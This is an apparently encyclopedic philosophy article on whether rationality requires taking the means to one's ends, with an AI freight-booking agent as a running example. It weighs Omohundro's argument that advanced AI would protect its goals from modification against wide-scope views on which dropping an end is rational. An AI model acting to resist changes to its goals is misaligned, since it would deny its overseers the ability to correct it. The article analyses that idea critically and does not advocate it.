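# Are Capable Agents Rationally Required to Have Coherent Goals?

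## The question and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental rationality, also called means-end rationality, is the part of practical rationality that concerns taking suitable means to one's ends. Almost everyone agrees that a rational agent needs it, but they agree much less about what it requires.

Suppose a freight company leaves its bookings to an AI agent. On Monday the agent decides to get a crate of machine parts to Anchorage by Friday. On Wednesday it learns that the last ship has sailed and that the crate can now arrive in time only by chartered plane, which would cost several times what the parts are worth. The agent can charter the plane, or it can give up the Friday deadline and tell the customer that the crate will be late. But it seems wrong for the agent to keep intending to deliver by Friday and believing that it must charter the plane to do so, yet never intend to charter it.

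Philosophers disagree about what rationality requires here. On one view, an agent with an end must take the necessary means, so the freight agent must charter the plane. On another, it may either charter the plane or give up the end (or give up the belief that it needs the plane, if a second ship turns up), and these responses are equally rational. AI theorists ask instead what a very capable system would in fact do. According to a well-known argument, it would act as if it were maximising one consistent measure of value, and would protect its goals from change. If that is right, an agent skilled at finding means will also have fixed goals. But if an agent can give up an end without being irrational, it can have that skill and still have goals that change, and the argument for fixed goals needs some other support.

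### Ends, means and intentions

An end, or goal, is something an agent intends to bring about. A final end is an end the agent pursues for its own sake. The freight agent presumably wants the crate in Anchorage by Friday for the sake of something else, such as keeping the customer, so Friday delivery is an end but not a final one.

Philosophers usually count as a means anything that may help to bring about an end, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains. A means can cause the end, as flicking a switch causes a room to light up. It can also be part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, or a precondition of it, as registering for a conference is a precondition of attending. Something that only raises the chance of success can also be a means, even if success remains unlikely.

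An agent is means-end incoherent when it intends an end, believes that it must intend a certain means to achieve it, and does not intend that means. Merely wanting the end is not enough. Someone can want a BMW and decline the sort of job that would pay for one without being incoherent. But if they intend to buy the car and believe that they must intend to take such a job to do it, they are incoherent if they don't intend to take one.

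The requirement is worded carefully to allow for cases that involve no incoherence. If the freight agent thought that a truck could also make it by Friday, refusing the plane would be no fault. A dentist who expects an extraction to hurt has to intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she does. A new doctoral student who knows that she will have to file some paperwork at the end of her degree need not intend to do so yet, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the day comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz has noted that, with all these exceptions, opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare. The requirement therefore rules out little, and an agent could overspend wildly on foolish projects for years without breaking it.

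### Preferences and utility

Decision theorists use different notions, and the AI debate has mostly borrowed theirs. To prefer A to B is, roughly, to take A to be more desirable or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers think of a preference as a judgment that explains what the agent chooses, while on the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, a preference is just a pattern of choice or a disposition to choose.

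Utility is a number that represents how an agent ranks its options. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether the traveller likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using lotteries to find out. We offer the traveller a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the gamble is exactly as attractive as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, and we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok gets 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, and the numbers would carry the same information.

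The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays 10 on heads and loses 4 on tails. The sum is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. If these figures are utilities, an agent that maximises expected utility will choose the bet over an option worth 2 but not over one worth 4. If they are pounds, 3 is only the bet's expected value in money, which is a poor guide for someone who needs their last four pounds for the bus home.

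The freight case looks different in these terms. A utility function covers both the price of the plane and the value of punctuality, so the agent compares the two options and takes the better one, which at that price is probably the late delivery. The Friday deadline has no special standing just because the agent chose it on Monday. An AI theorist might add that the agent's goal never changed, since the agent served the same utility function all week and only dropped a plan.

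The word "goal" can mean different things. The paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) asks whether a rational agent must preserve its goals, and much of the dispute about it on the forum LessWrong came from different uses of the word. A co-author defined a goal there as an end that an agent intends to bring about. A critic had in mind something like the total number of paperclips an agent makes over its whole lifespan. An agent can abandon the first kind of goal and do something else, but abandoning the second kind lowers the total it is using to choose, at least if it judges the future by its current goal.

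### Three things called coherent goals

The claim that a capable agent will have coherent goals can mean three things. It can mean that the agent has means-end coherence, which concerns how its intentions and beliefs fit together at one time. It can mean that the agent has consistent preferences, so that its ranking of options satisfies certain formal axioms. One such axiom, transitivity, forbids ranking A over B, B over C and C over A. Or it can mean that the agent keeps the same final goals over time. An agent can lack any one of these while having the other two.

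The philosopher John Broome describes a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that to survive he must intend to go through the open window. Instead, he sits on the sill and sings until the flames reach him. He intends to live throughout, and we can suppose that he ranks life over death as consistently as anyone does. But he lacks means-end coherence, because he does not intend the means that he knows his goal requires.

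A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis has circular preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used this example to show how such preferences waste resources. On every leg the traveller forms an intention, buys the right ticket and arrives, and the preferences never change. But because they are circular, the traveller keeps spending time and money on trips and ends up no better off.

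The same lecture describes an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It might buy shelves in March and matches in April. Its goals change between the two months, but in each month its means suit its ends and its preferences can satisfy every axiom. Omohundro offered the case as a reason for an agent to guard its goals, and the agent in March would surely agree. But the agent is consistent at every moment, so a reason to avoid becoming a book-burner must come from something beyond that consistency.

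The burning hotel example also shows why the definition of a preference matters. If preferences are judgments, the singer prefers living and acts against that preference. If they are only patterns of choice, his staying on the sill reveals a preference for staying there, so his actions match his preferences. The same problem arises whenever someone tries to judge an AI system's coherence from its behaviour alone.

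Current AI systems show some sign of the same separation between consistency and constancy. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that larger language models have more consistent preferences, but that the personas of current models drift over long conversations and working sessions. The claim about consistency is disputed. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether models' stated preferences carry over to new cases, and its results call their coherence into question.

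### Being incoherent, having reason, and what an agent will do

Suppose the freight agent still intends to deliver by Friday and still believes that it must charter the plane to do so, but does not intend to charter it. One could make three claims about this case. The first is that the agent is incoherent. The second is that it has reason not to be in this state, or ought not to be. The third is that a capable agent would not be in this state. The first two claims are normative because they measure the agent against a standard. The third is a prediction, and whether it is true depends on what capable agents do.

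What coherence requires can differ from what an agent has reason to do. Imagine a madman who wants a nuclear war above all else, intends to start one, and knows that intending to press a certain button will do it. If he intends to press it, his attitudes are coherent. He ought to press it if reasons come from an agent's strongest desires, but presumably ought not to if they come from what is actually valuable. In a milder case, someone mixes tonic with petrol that she believes is gin. Her attitudes are coherent, but drinking the mixture would be a mistake.

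Philosophers often call coherence among one's attitudes "structural rationality" and responsiveness to reasons "substantive rationality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), we need to know less about someone to judge whether they are coherent than to judge whether they are responding well to reasons. To say whether someone is right to aim for medical school, we would need to know their chances, the costs and whether they would like being a doctor. But if they intend to go, believe they must take the entrance exam to do so, and do not intend to take it, we can call them incoherent without knowing anything else about them. Some philosophers think the two kinds of rationality are ultimately the same, and others doubt that there is any reason to be coherent as such.

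Neither normative claim implies the prediction, because a standard can be correct even if many people violate it. Decision theorists have long distinguished how people ought to choose from how they do choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) recounts how experiments in psychology and economics, from the mid-1960s onwards, challenged expected utility as a description of people's actual choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that an AI whose preferences expose it to losses may never detect the flaw, may find the losses too small to bother with, or may be unable to change its preferences. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, notes that the theorem he relied on does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser.

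The prediction could also come true independently of either normative claim. Omohundro argued that rivals in a market, and competing species in nature, exploit irrational behaviour and so tend to remove it. Such selection would work even on creatures that had no reason to be coherent, or had one and never noticed it. But the AI argument usually links the claims, reasoning that a capable agent is good at achieving its ends, that incoherence gets in the way of this, and that a capable agent will therefore be coherent. The argument then depends on exactly what gets in the way. The freight agent avoids means-end incoherence whether it charters the plane or gives up on Friday, so means-end coherence alone cannot support a prediction that it will keep its end.

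### Where the two debates came from

The philosophical debate has roots in the eighteenth century. David Hume denied that reason can condemn a person's ends, however ruinous, unless they rest on a false belief. Immanuel Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within their power, so far as reason has decisive influence on them. He thought this needed no special discussion, but philosophers have since discussed it at length. The current literature goes back to work of the 1970s and 1980s, above all Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983). Darwall wanted to block the inference from "it is irrational not to intend the means to one's ends" to "one's ends give one reasons". He therefore treated the requirement to intend the means as one of coherence, which by itself implies nothing about what anyone has reason to do. He treated the principle of maximising utility,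 given one's beliefs and preferences, in a similar way.

AI theorists instead used the utility principle to predict what advanced AI systems would be like. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design that he traced to von Neumann's work in microeconomics. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to represent their goals as utility functions and to protect those functions from modification. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

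The ideas borrowed from economics are still in use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), written to draw mathematicians into the field, gives theorems of this family as one answer to why agents would maximise expected utility, though it counts their assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback. The philosophers' distinctions have had less influence on work about AI. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* is an exception. It relies on the difference between means-rationality (taking suitable means to the ends one has) and ends-rationality (choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons), and concludes that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. In the LessWrong thread, its author added that the paper makes a claim about what would be irrational and does not predict that AI systems will change their goals.

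## Two readings of the requirement to take the means

On Wednesday the freight agent still intends to deliver by Friday, believes it can do so only if it intends to charter the plane, and does not intend to charter it. Philosophers largely agree that anyone in this state violates some requirement of rationality. They disagree about which one, partly because the obvious wording, "if you intend the end, you must intend the means", is ambiguous. The "must" can apply only to "intend the means" or to the whole sentence.

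### The two formulas

Suppose that E is an end and M is a means to it. Let IE stand for "you intend E", IM for "you intend M", and B for "you believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M". Let R( ) mean that rationality requires whatever is inside the brackets, and let the arrow mean "if … then".

On the narrow-scope reading, if you intend E and have that belief, then rationality requires you to intend M:

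(IE & B) → R(IM)

On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires that, if you intend E and have that belief, then you intend M:

R((IE & B) → IM)

The scope of R is the part of the formula it applies to. In the narrow formula R applies only to the intention to take the means, and in the wide formula it applies to the whole conditional.

"Rationality requires" can be read in two ways. In *Practical reason*, Broome contrasts "survival requires you to drink water", which means that you cannot survive without water, with "the law requires you to pay taxes", which means that the law prescribes it. He thinks we naturally read "rationality requires" in the second way. You cannot be rational without being alive, but nobody would say that rationality requires you to be alive.

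The arrow is what logicians call a material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So, as Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, points out, only one combination of attitudes violates the wide-scope requirement. An agent can have or lack each of the three attitudes, which gives eight combinations:

| | Intends E | Has belief B | Intends M | Wide-scope requirement | Narrow-scope requirement |
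|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | met | applies, met |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | **violated** | applies, **violated** |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | met | does not apply |
| 4 | yes | no | no | met | does not apply |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | met | does not apply |
| 6 | no | yes | no | met | does not apply |
| 7 | no | no | yes | met | does not apply |
| 8 | no | no | no | met | does not apply |

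Some of the permitted combinations are odd. In row 7, the freight agent intends to charter a plane although it has no Friday delivery to make and doesn't believe that such a delivery would require the plane. Chartering it may waste money, but the combination is not means-end incoherent.

On both readings, an agent is irrational only in row 2, so an example of someone who simply fails to intend the means cannot show which reading is right. On the narrow reading, rationality requires an agent that has the end and the belief to intend the means. On the wide reading, it requires only that the agent not be in row 2. A single change of attitude is enough to leave that row, so the freight agent can decide to charter the plane (row 1), stop believing that it needs the plane (row 4), or give up its Friday goal (row 6).

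Row 6 matters most for whether a capable agent must have fixed goals. The agent in that row has given up its end, so it violates neither requirement: it meets the wide-scope one, and the narrow-scope one no longer applies to it. Philosophers still dispute whether giving up the end is as rational a response as taking the means.

### Detaching the requirement from its condition

The narrow formula has a consequence that the wide one lacks. Combine it with the facts about the agent:

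1. (IE & B) → R(IM)
2. IE & B
3. Therefore R(IM)

This is modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Applied to what the freight agent intends and believes, it gives the unconditional conclusion that rationality requires the agent to intend to charter the plane. Philosophers call this step detachment because it separates the requirement from its condition.

If we replace line 1 with the wide formula, line 3 no longer follows. The wide formula places a conditional inside the requirement, and modus ponens applies only when the conditional is itself a premise. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, compares this to an argument about necessity. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. Even if the cat is on the mat, it doesn't follow that something is necessarily on the mat, since the cat could have gone elsewhere.

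Reasoning about beliefs is similar. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, considers someone who believes p and also believes that if p then q. It does not follow that this person ought to believe q. If the grounds for p are poor and there is good evidence against q, the best response may be to stop believing p.

The conclusion would follow from the wide formula if rationality also required the agent to intend E and to have the belief. In standard systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, a requirement that p and a requirement that if p then q together yield a requirement that q. On Monday the freight agent chose Friday, but that choice does not show that rationality requires it to aim for Friday. Deriving a requirement to charter the plane in this way would take a separate argument that rationality requires that end.

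### The ruler and the rival

The main argument for the wide reading concerns bad ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to stay in power and believes that this will happen only if they intend to kill a rival. Call this person the ruler. On the narrow reading, we can argue as follows:

1. If the ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this will happen only if he intends to kill his rival, then rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival.
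2. He has that intention and that belief.
3. So rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival.
4. People ought to do whatever rationality requires of them.
5. So he ought to intend to kill his rival.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe. The ruler seems to have made a murderous intention right just by being determined to keep his job. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and have discussed it since Michael Bratman's work on intention in the 1980s. The problem arises even when the end isn't wicked. In Rippon's example, someone with no reason to drink a glass of petrol acquires a reason to drink it by adopting the bizarre aim of filling their stomach with any liquid. Broome has pointed out that beliefs would raise the same problem. If believing something gave us reason to believe whatever follows from it, every belief would support itself, because every proposition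 follows from itself.

On the wide reading, premise 1 becomes a requirement on the whole combination, and line 3 no longer follows. Even if we keep premise 4, we can conclude only that the ruler ought either to give up his intention to stay in power, or to give up his belief about the rival, or to intend to kill the rival. He can meet this requirement by resigning. If murder is wrong, he presumably ought to resign, though coherence alone does not require him to choose that option.

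Thomas Hill defended a view of this kind in a 1973 article on Kant's hypothetical imperative, and Stephen Darwall did so in *Impartial Reason*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's adaptation of Darwall's example, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver. If Jo doesn't intend to use a cleaver, Jo is irrational, but on Darwall's view it doesn't follow that Jo has any reason to use one. In 1999 Broome argued in *Normative requirements (Rationality, correct reasoning)* that such requirements differ from reasons and that philosophers had wrongly confused the two. Wallace took up Broome's idea in 2001 and described the principle as a non-detachable constraint on combinations of attitudes.

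The wide reading also explains why a person can pursue a bad end well or badly. Wallace imagines people who decide, against their better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight, and who ingeniously track down the one shop that sells it. He calls this skill "cleverness". Rippon calls people who lack it "obtuse", and uses the contrast to pose a dilemma. If people have reason to take the means to whatever ends they have, we get bootstrapping. If they have reason to take the means only to ends they should have, it's hard to see why someone with a worthless end is any more rational for pursuing it cleverly. On the wide reading, the clever drinker meets a requirement that the obtuse one breaks, even if neither has a reason to buy rum.

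### Other ways to avoid the conclusion

The argument about the ruler also depends on premise 4, so one could keep the narrow reading and reject that premise instead. Broome himself came to doubt it. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome (2005) observes that grammar, law and convention all require things of us. Convention requires you to offer your right hand when you mean to shake hands, but this leaves open whether you have reason to do what convention requires. He thinks the same question is open for rationality, and says he was careless in earlier work when he used "ought" for its requirements.

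Without premise 4, the narrow reading implies only that the ruler does not meet the standard of rationality while he has his end and his belief but does not intend the murder. This is much less shocking, and the wide reading implies it too, since he is in row 2. So the bootstrapping case is strong evidence against combining the narrow reading with premise 4, but much weaker evidence against the narrow reading alone. Whether premise 4 is true depends on whether there is any reason to be coherent, which philosophers still dispute.

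Another possibility is to weaken "ought" to "has a reason". Way considers someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that they must stand in line to ride it, but doesn't intend to stand in line. Perhaps they ought not to be at the fair at all, but they could still have some reason to stand in line. Way objects that the weaker claim doesn't explain what is wrong with them. We all fail to do many things we have some reason to do, and there is usually nothing wrong with that, but there is something wrong with intending to ride while not intending to stand in line.

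Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, thinks that philosophers have been too quick to find the weakened conclusion absurd. People normally mention a reason only if it is weighty enough to matter, so "you have a reason to do this" can sound false when the reason is real but tiny. He suggests that you have a reason to eat your car, namely that it contains your recommended daily allowance of iron. The claim sounds slightly less absurd once he names the reason, and less absurd still when he adds that it is about as weak as reasons get. Similarly, aspiring axe-murderers might have very weak reasons to practise their swings. Schroeder's point makes our intuitions about such cases less reliable. But a reason that weak cannot explain why incoherence always seems to be a fault, so Way's objection still stands.

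Joseph Raz objected that the wide reading still leads to bootstrapped reasons. Suppose the ruler has a reason either to give up his end or to take the means. On Raz's view, someone with a reason to do one thing or another has a reason to do each, though not a reason to do both. If you have a reason to buy a gallon of milk and the shop sells two brands, it seems that you have a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B. By the same principle, the ruler has a reason to kill his rival.

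Broome replies with a counterexample. You can avoid being hungry this afternoon by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but it doesn't follow that you have any reason to kill yourself. According to Rippon, Raz was willing to accept that you do, and the disagreement comes from a mistake about what we mean when we say that someone has a reason to do one thing or another. But the dispute is about reasons, and "ought" works differently. If you ought to buy milk and there are two brands, it doesn't follow that you ought to buy brand A. So even if Raz is right about reasons, it doesn't follow that the ruler ought to kill his rival, at least if he can give up his end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* discusses the harder case of a ruler who cannot change his end or his belief.

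### Which means the requirement covers

Both formulas contain the belief that you will achieve E only if you intend M, which is more specific than the belief that E requires M. Broome (2005) makes the difference explicit by splitting the first belief in two. The agent believes that E will come about only if M does, and that M will come about only if the agent now intends it.

In his example, the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten the next morning. She believes she will catch it only if she is awake at six. But she also intends to get up at five to feed the corgis, so she expects to be awake at six anyway. She can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six, because she doesn't believe her being awake depends on her intending it. For the same reason, the dentist need not intend her patient's pain.

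This extra belief solves a problem that Wallace had raised for an earlier account of Broome's. In Wallace's example, he needs to reach an eleven o'clock class. To get there he must leave by half past ten, and he must also crush many of the acorns that are all over the road. Broome had explained means-end coherence by the logical relations between what we intend and what we believe, and those relations are the same for leaving on time and for crushing acorns. So his account seemed to require Wallace to intend to crush acorns, unless Broome could say what makes something a means and not just a consequence. In the 2005 version Broome doesn't need that distinction, because Wallace knows that the acorns will get crushed whether or not he intends it, while his leaving on time depends on his intending to.

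### When the agent must intend the means

The word "now" exempts people like a new doctoral student who believes she must intend to file her final paperwork one day, but not that she must intend it today.

Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, adds that changing one's mind takes time. A swimmer who decides to enter tomorrow's race and learns that he must register is not irrational in the instant before he intends to register. Brunero suggests allowing a grace period, although he doubts that anyone can specify its length. For a clear violation, Brunero has to rule out all such excuses. Suppose the swimmer has long intended to race and believed that he must intend to register. Others have pointed this out and left him plenty of time to think, and the registration window is about to close, so he can't put it off. If he still doesn't intend to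 register, he is incoherent.

### Means that would be enough but are not necessary

Most everyday means are not strictly necessary. Brunero shows that we cannot extend the requirement to them just by replacing "necessary" with "sufficient". He imagines wanting to donate to a charity, knowing that either posting a cheque or putting cash in a donation box would be enough. If rationality required him to intend every means he believed to be sufficient, he would have to intend both, but it is not irrational to post the cheque and ignore the box.

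The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum defends a weaker rule, on which an agent is irrational if it knowingly fails to pursue any sufficient means to an end it is pursuing. The donor satisfies this rule by posting the cheque. Brunero objects with the case of Patty, the head of a philosophy department, who wants to hire a logician and needs the dean's approval. She knows that blackmail would work but refuses on principle. She lobbies committee members and writes a detailed request instead, unsure whether any of this will succeed. She knowingly passes up the only means she believes to be sufficient, yet she does not seem irrational.

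Tenenbaum could reply that Patty's end is only to *try* to get a hire, and that lobbying is enough for that. Brunero answers with a second version of Patty. The mathematics department has offered to give up a post, and she only has to collect the paperwork from its building. But she has a phobia of the building, so she refuses to go and lobbies the committee instead. If being unwilling to take the means turned her end into mere trying, this Patty would be as rational as the first, and Brunero thinks she clearly isn't. The two differ in whether they have good reasons for refusing, and we can't find that out by checking whether their intentions and beliefs are coherent.

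The question is simpler when the means are necessary. If Patty came to believe that she could get a hire only by intending to blackmail the dean, she could not coherently keep the end and refuse the means. On the wide reading, she could meet the requirement by giving up on the hire, as most people would advise.

### Why violations may be rare

Given these refinements, an agent can have an end and not be taking steps towards it for many reasons that don't make it incoherent. It may know of another route, expect the means to come about anyway, plan to act later, or have tried and failed. Broome notes in *Practical reason* that something outside your mind can stop you from taking a means without making you any less rational. The requirement is about what an agent intends, so an observer who sees only that the agent did nothing cannot tell whether it was incoherent.

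The strength of the agent's belief matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who believes they will arrive on time only if they steal their neighbour's car, which they are unwilling to do, but who sees a very small chance of making it by bike. Carlos Nuñez has argued that they may rationally go on intending to arrive on time. One could answer that they now only aim to arrive on time and no longer intend to. Either way they are not irrational, so even a firm belief that there is only one means may not be enough to violate the requirement.

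Some philosophers think that incoherence is also hard to sustain once we notice it. Alex Worsnip has defended the view that having an intention is partly a matter of being disposed to revise your attitudes when you see that they clash. Suppose someone is fully aware that they must get on their bike now to go shopping today, and that they don't intend to get on it, but feels no pull to change anything. On this view, they arguably don't intend to go shopping, which would put them in row 6 of the table.

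*Against All Reason?* goes further and argues that no version of the requirement is both possible to violate and reasonable to expect people to follow. Most philosophers in this debate think people do violate it, and Broome's man singing on the windowsill looks like an example. But if noticing incoherence usually ends it, an agent that keeps track of its own attitudes will seldom stay incoherent for long.

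## Whether giving up the end is as rational as taking the means

The wide-scope requirement doesn't settle whether the freight agent should charter the plane, give up the Friday deadline or stop believing that it needs the plane. Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny objected in the mid-2000s that these responses are not equally rational (the "symmetry objection"), and Matthew Bedke and Benjamin Kiesewetter have since made similar arguments. If giving up an end were always less rational than taking the means, a highly rational agent would tend to keep pursuing its goals even when the means turned out to have serious drawbacks.

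### Why the responses seem unequal

Brunero considers someone who intends to pass a test and believes they must intend to study in order to pass, but doesn't intend to study. Deciding to study seems the most rational way to resolve the conflict. Giving up on passing seems less rational, and deciding that studying isn't necessary seems the least rational.

Dropping the belief can be irrational. Suppose the freight agent stops believing that it needs the plane because the plane is so expensive. This is wishful thinking, since the price of a plane is no evidence that another ship will sail. But it puts the agent in row 4 of the table, which the wide reading permits.

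The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving up an end can look like escaping a requirement rather than complying with it. If the law requires car owners to have insurance, someone who sells an uninsured car stops breaking the law, but it would be odd to say that they did what the law required. On the narrow reading, giving up an end is this kind of escape. But this hardly matters for whether a capable agent may change its goals, because on either reading the freight agent violates no requirement by giving up its Friday goal.

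Schroeder's main example is about conscience. It seems irrational to believe that you ought to do something without intending to do it. You can resolve this by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. But if you drop the belief because you weren't going to act on it anyway, you are rationalizing, and Schroeder complains that the wide reading treats this as no worse than following your conscience. In *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, Way points out a similar contrast for means and ends. Taking the means because you are pursuing the end is part of being resolute, while giving up the end because you aren't going to take the means is irresolute.

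Defenders of the wide reading think its symmetry is an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. She would hardly be irrational if she dropped this belief instead of forming the intention to act on it.

### What the change is based on

Way agrees with Schroeder that rationalizing is worse than following one's conscience, but denies that this counts against the wide reading. A combination of attitudes can be irrational even if some ways of getting out of it are irrational too. We already need to distinguish whether an attitude is rational to have from whether someone has it for good reasons. If the evidence supports a belief but you hold it out of wishful thinking, you are not rational in holding it. So Way argues that, besides requirements on combinations of attitudes,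 a theory of rationality needs "basing principles", which specify what an attitude may be based on. These can explain what is wrong with rationalizing.

Way sketches two accounts of such principles without choosing between them. One treats a good basis like a valid argument, so that if an attitude is correct, the attitude based on it must be correct too. Following your conscience passes this test, because if you ought to visit your aunt, it is correct to intend to visit her. Rationalizing fails it, because it can be true that you won't visit her even though you ought to. On the other account, a belief is a good basis for dropping an attitude only if what you believe would, if true, be a reason against that attitude.

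The second account gives plausible results for the freight agent. The plane costs several times what the parts are worth. That is a reason against delivering by Friday, so the agent can rationally drop the deadline because of it, but it is no reason to believe that another ship will sail. This explains much of the difference between changing the goal and changing the belief.

Schroeder expected this kind of reply and thought it would collapse the wide reading into the narrow one. If a further principle forbids you to drop your belief, the only way to satisfy everything is to form the intention, so it seems you are required to form it. Way answers that the further principle forbids only dropping the belief on a bad basis. The plane's price is a bad basis for the freight agent to drop its belief that it needs the plane, but the port's announcement of another sailing is not. The agent can therefore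 obey both principles without chartering the plane.

Way has also proposed a formulation on which dropping the belief is not a way of satisfying the requirement at all. In the notation of the two earlier formulas, it is:

B → R(IE → IM)

If the freight agent believes that it needs the plane to deliver by Friday, rationality requires it either to intend to charter the plane or to give up its intention to deliver by Friday. The requirement no longer applies if the agent loses that belief. This formulation therefore treats the belief differently but leaves the agent just as free to change its goals.

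Shpall (2011), in *Wide and narrow scope*, accepts wide-scope requirements but argues that they can't be the whole theory. He imagines that Bob and Bill each believe they ought to ask Jenny on a date. Bob's belief is foolish, because Jenny has scorned all his attempts at conversation and he is in no state to be turned down. Bill has good reason to think she would like to go out with him. If each man forms the intention to ask her because of his belief, both are rational in the same important respect. But if each gives up his belief, only Bob does something rational.

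Shpall concludes that there is always something rational about acting on such a belief, but that this isn't always true of giving it up. He calls the missing notion "rational commitment" and thinks narrow-scope principles describe it correctly. Bob's belief commits him to intending to ask Jenny out, although rationality doesn't require him to have that intention. For Shpall, no competing rational consideration can outweigh a requirement, and a foolish belief isn't enough to create one. If we extend this to means and ends, the freight agent's intention to deliver by Friday commits it to the plane, but dropping the deadline could still be more rational.

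The cases of conscience may also make the objection look stronger than it is. Way notes that Schroeder and Kolodny argue mostly from these cases, where the asymmetry is most striking. Bill's belief that he ought to ask Jenny out can be true, and if it is, he makes a mistake by giving it up. The freight agent's choice of Friday was neither true nor false, and if the reasons for and against Friday were evenly balanced on Monday, the agent makes no comparable mistake by dropping it when the price goes up.

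Still, there seems to be something wrong with people who drop their ends at the first inconvenience. Brunero treats this separately from the problem about beliefs, and draws on Michael Bratman's work on planning. Bratman argues that people need intentions because they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate with themselves and others, and that the same needs give them reason to have more general policies. If one of Brunero's characters, Candice, has no such policy for governing herself, he is no longer inclined to call her instrumentally irrational, though she may deserve criticism on other grounds. This suggests that being fickle about one's ends is irrational mainly for agents that have such policies, and that means-end coherence alone doesn't forbid it.

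### Requirements on states and on processes

Kolodny's version of the objection starts from the observation that we judge people by how they change their minds as well as by the attitudes they have at any one moment. He imagines a bolt of lightning jolting him out of two inconsistent beliefs. His new state is better than his old one, but the change was not rational. He therefore distinguishes state requirements from process requirements. A state requirement forbids being in a certain state, such as row 2 of the table. A process requirement governs how an agent is to form, keep or revise its attitudes from now on.

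A state requirement does not settle which attitude a person should change. The wide and narrow formulas both forbid only row 2, so if they are only about states, the choice between them makes little practical difference. Kolodny thinks that genuine requirements are about processes, because a requirement should be able to guide deliberation, and people can't work out what to do from a ban on a state. Kiesewetter has replied that reasons for belief are reasons to be in a state, and they guide us well enough.

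Kolodny then proposes a test. If rationality leaves open which of two conflicting attitudes to drop, you must be able to reason from either one to dropping the other. The test also applies when one side of the conflict is the lack of an attitude. The freight agent can reason from its end and its belief to an intention to charter the plane. To resolve the conflict the other way, it would have to reason from *not* intending to charter the plane to giving up its end. But reasoning starts from attitudes the agent has, and the lack of an intention is not an attitude, so the wide-scope requirement fails the test. On a narrow-scope process requirement, the agent must resolve the conflict by forming the intention to take the means.

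Way thinks the test is too strict, because a combination of attitudes can be irrational even when one of them is faultless. Suppose you know that you ought to visit your aunt but don't intend to. You are irrational, but your knowledge isn't at fault, and it would be absurd to say that you must be able to give it up through reasoning.

Way also shows that a wide-scope process requirement need not mention reasoning. Adapted to means and ends, Kolodny's version requires an incoherent agent either to form the intention to take the means *because of* its end and belief, or to drop the end *because of* its lack of that intention. Way's simpler version requires only that the agent form the intention or drop the end. This version can guide deliberation because it requires the agent to do something, and basing principles can rule out bad ways of doing it. Kolodny's version also seems too demanding.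 If the freight agent charters the plane because five other customers want space on it, it has resolved its incoherence without reasoning from the Friday deadline.

Kolodny's test also leaves out everything the agent thinks apart from the conflicting attitudes. The freight agent believes that the plane costs more than the parts are worth, and this belief gives it a basis for dropping the deadline. Kolodny himself says that it is rational to give up one of two inconsistent beliefs in light of evidence against it. So even if his argument works, it counts only against dropping an end merely because one does not intend the means. It does not show that dropping the deadline because the plane costs too much is less rational than paying for the plane.

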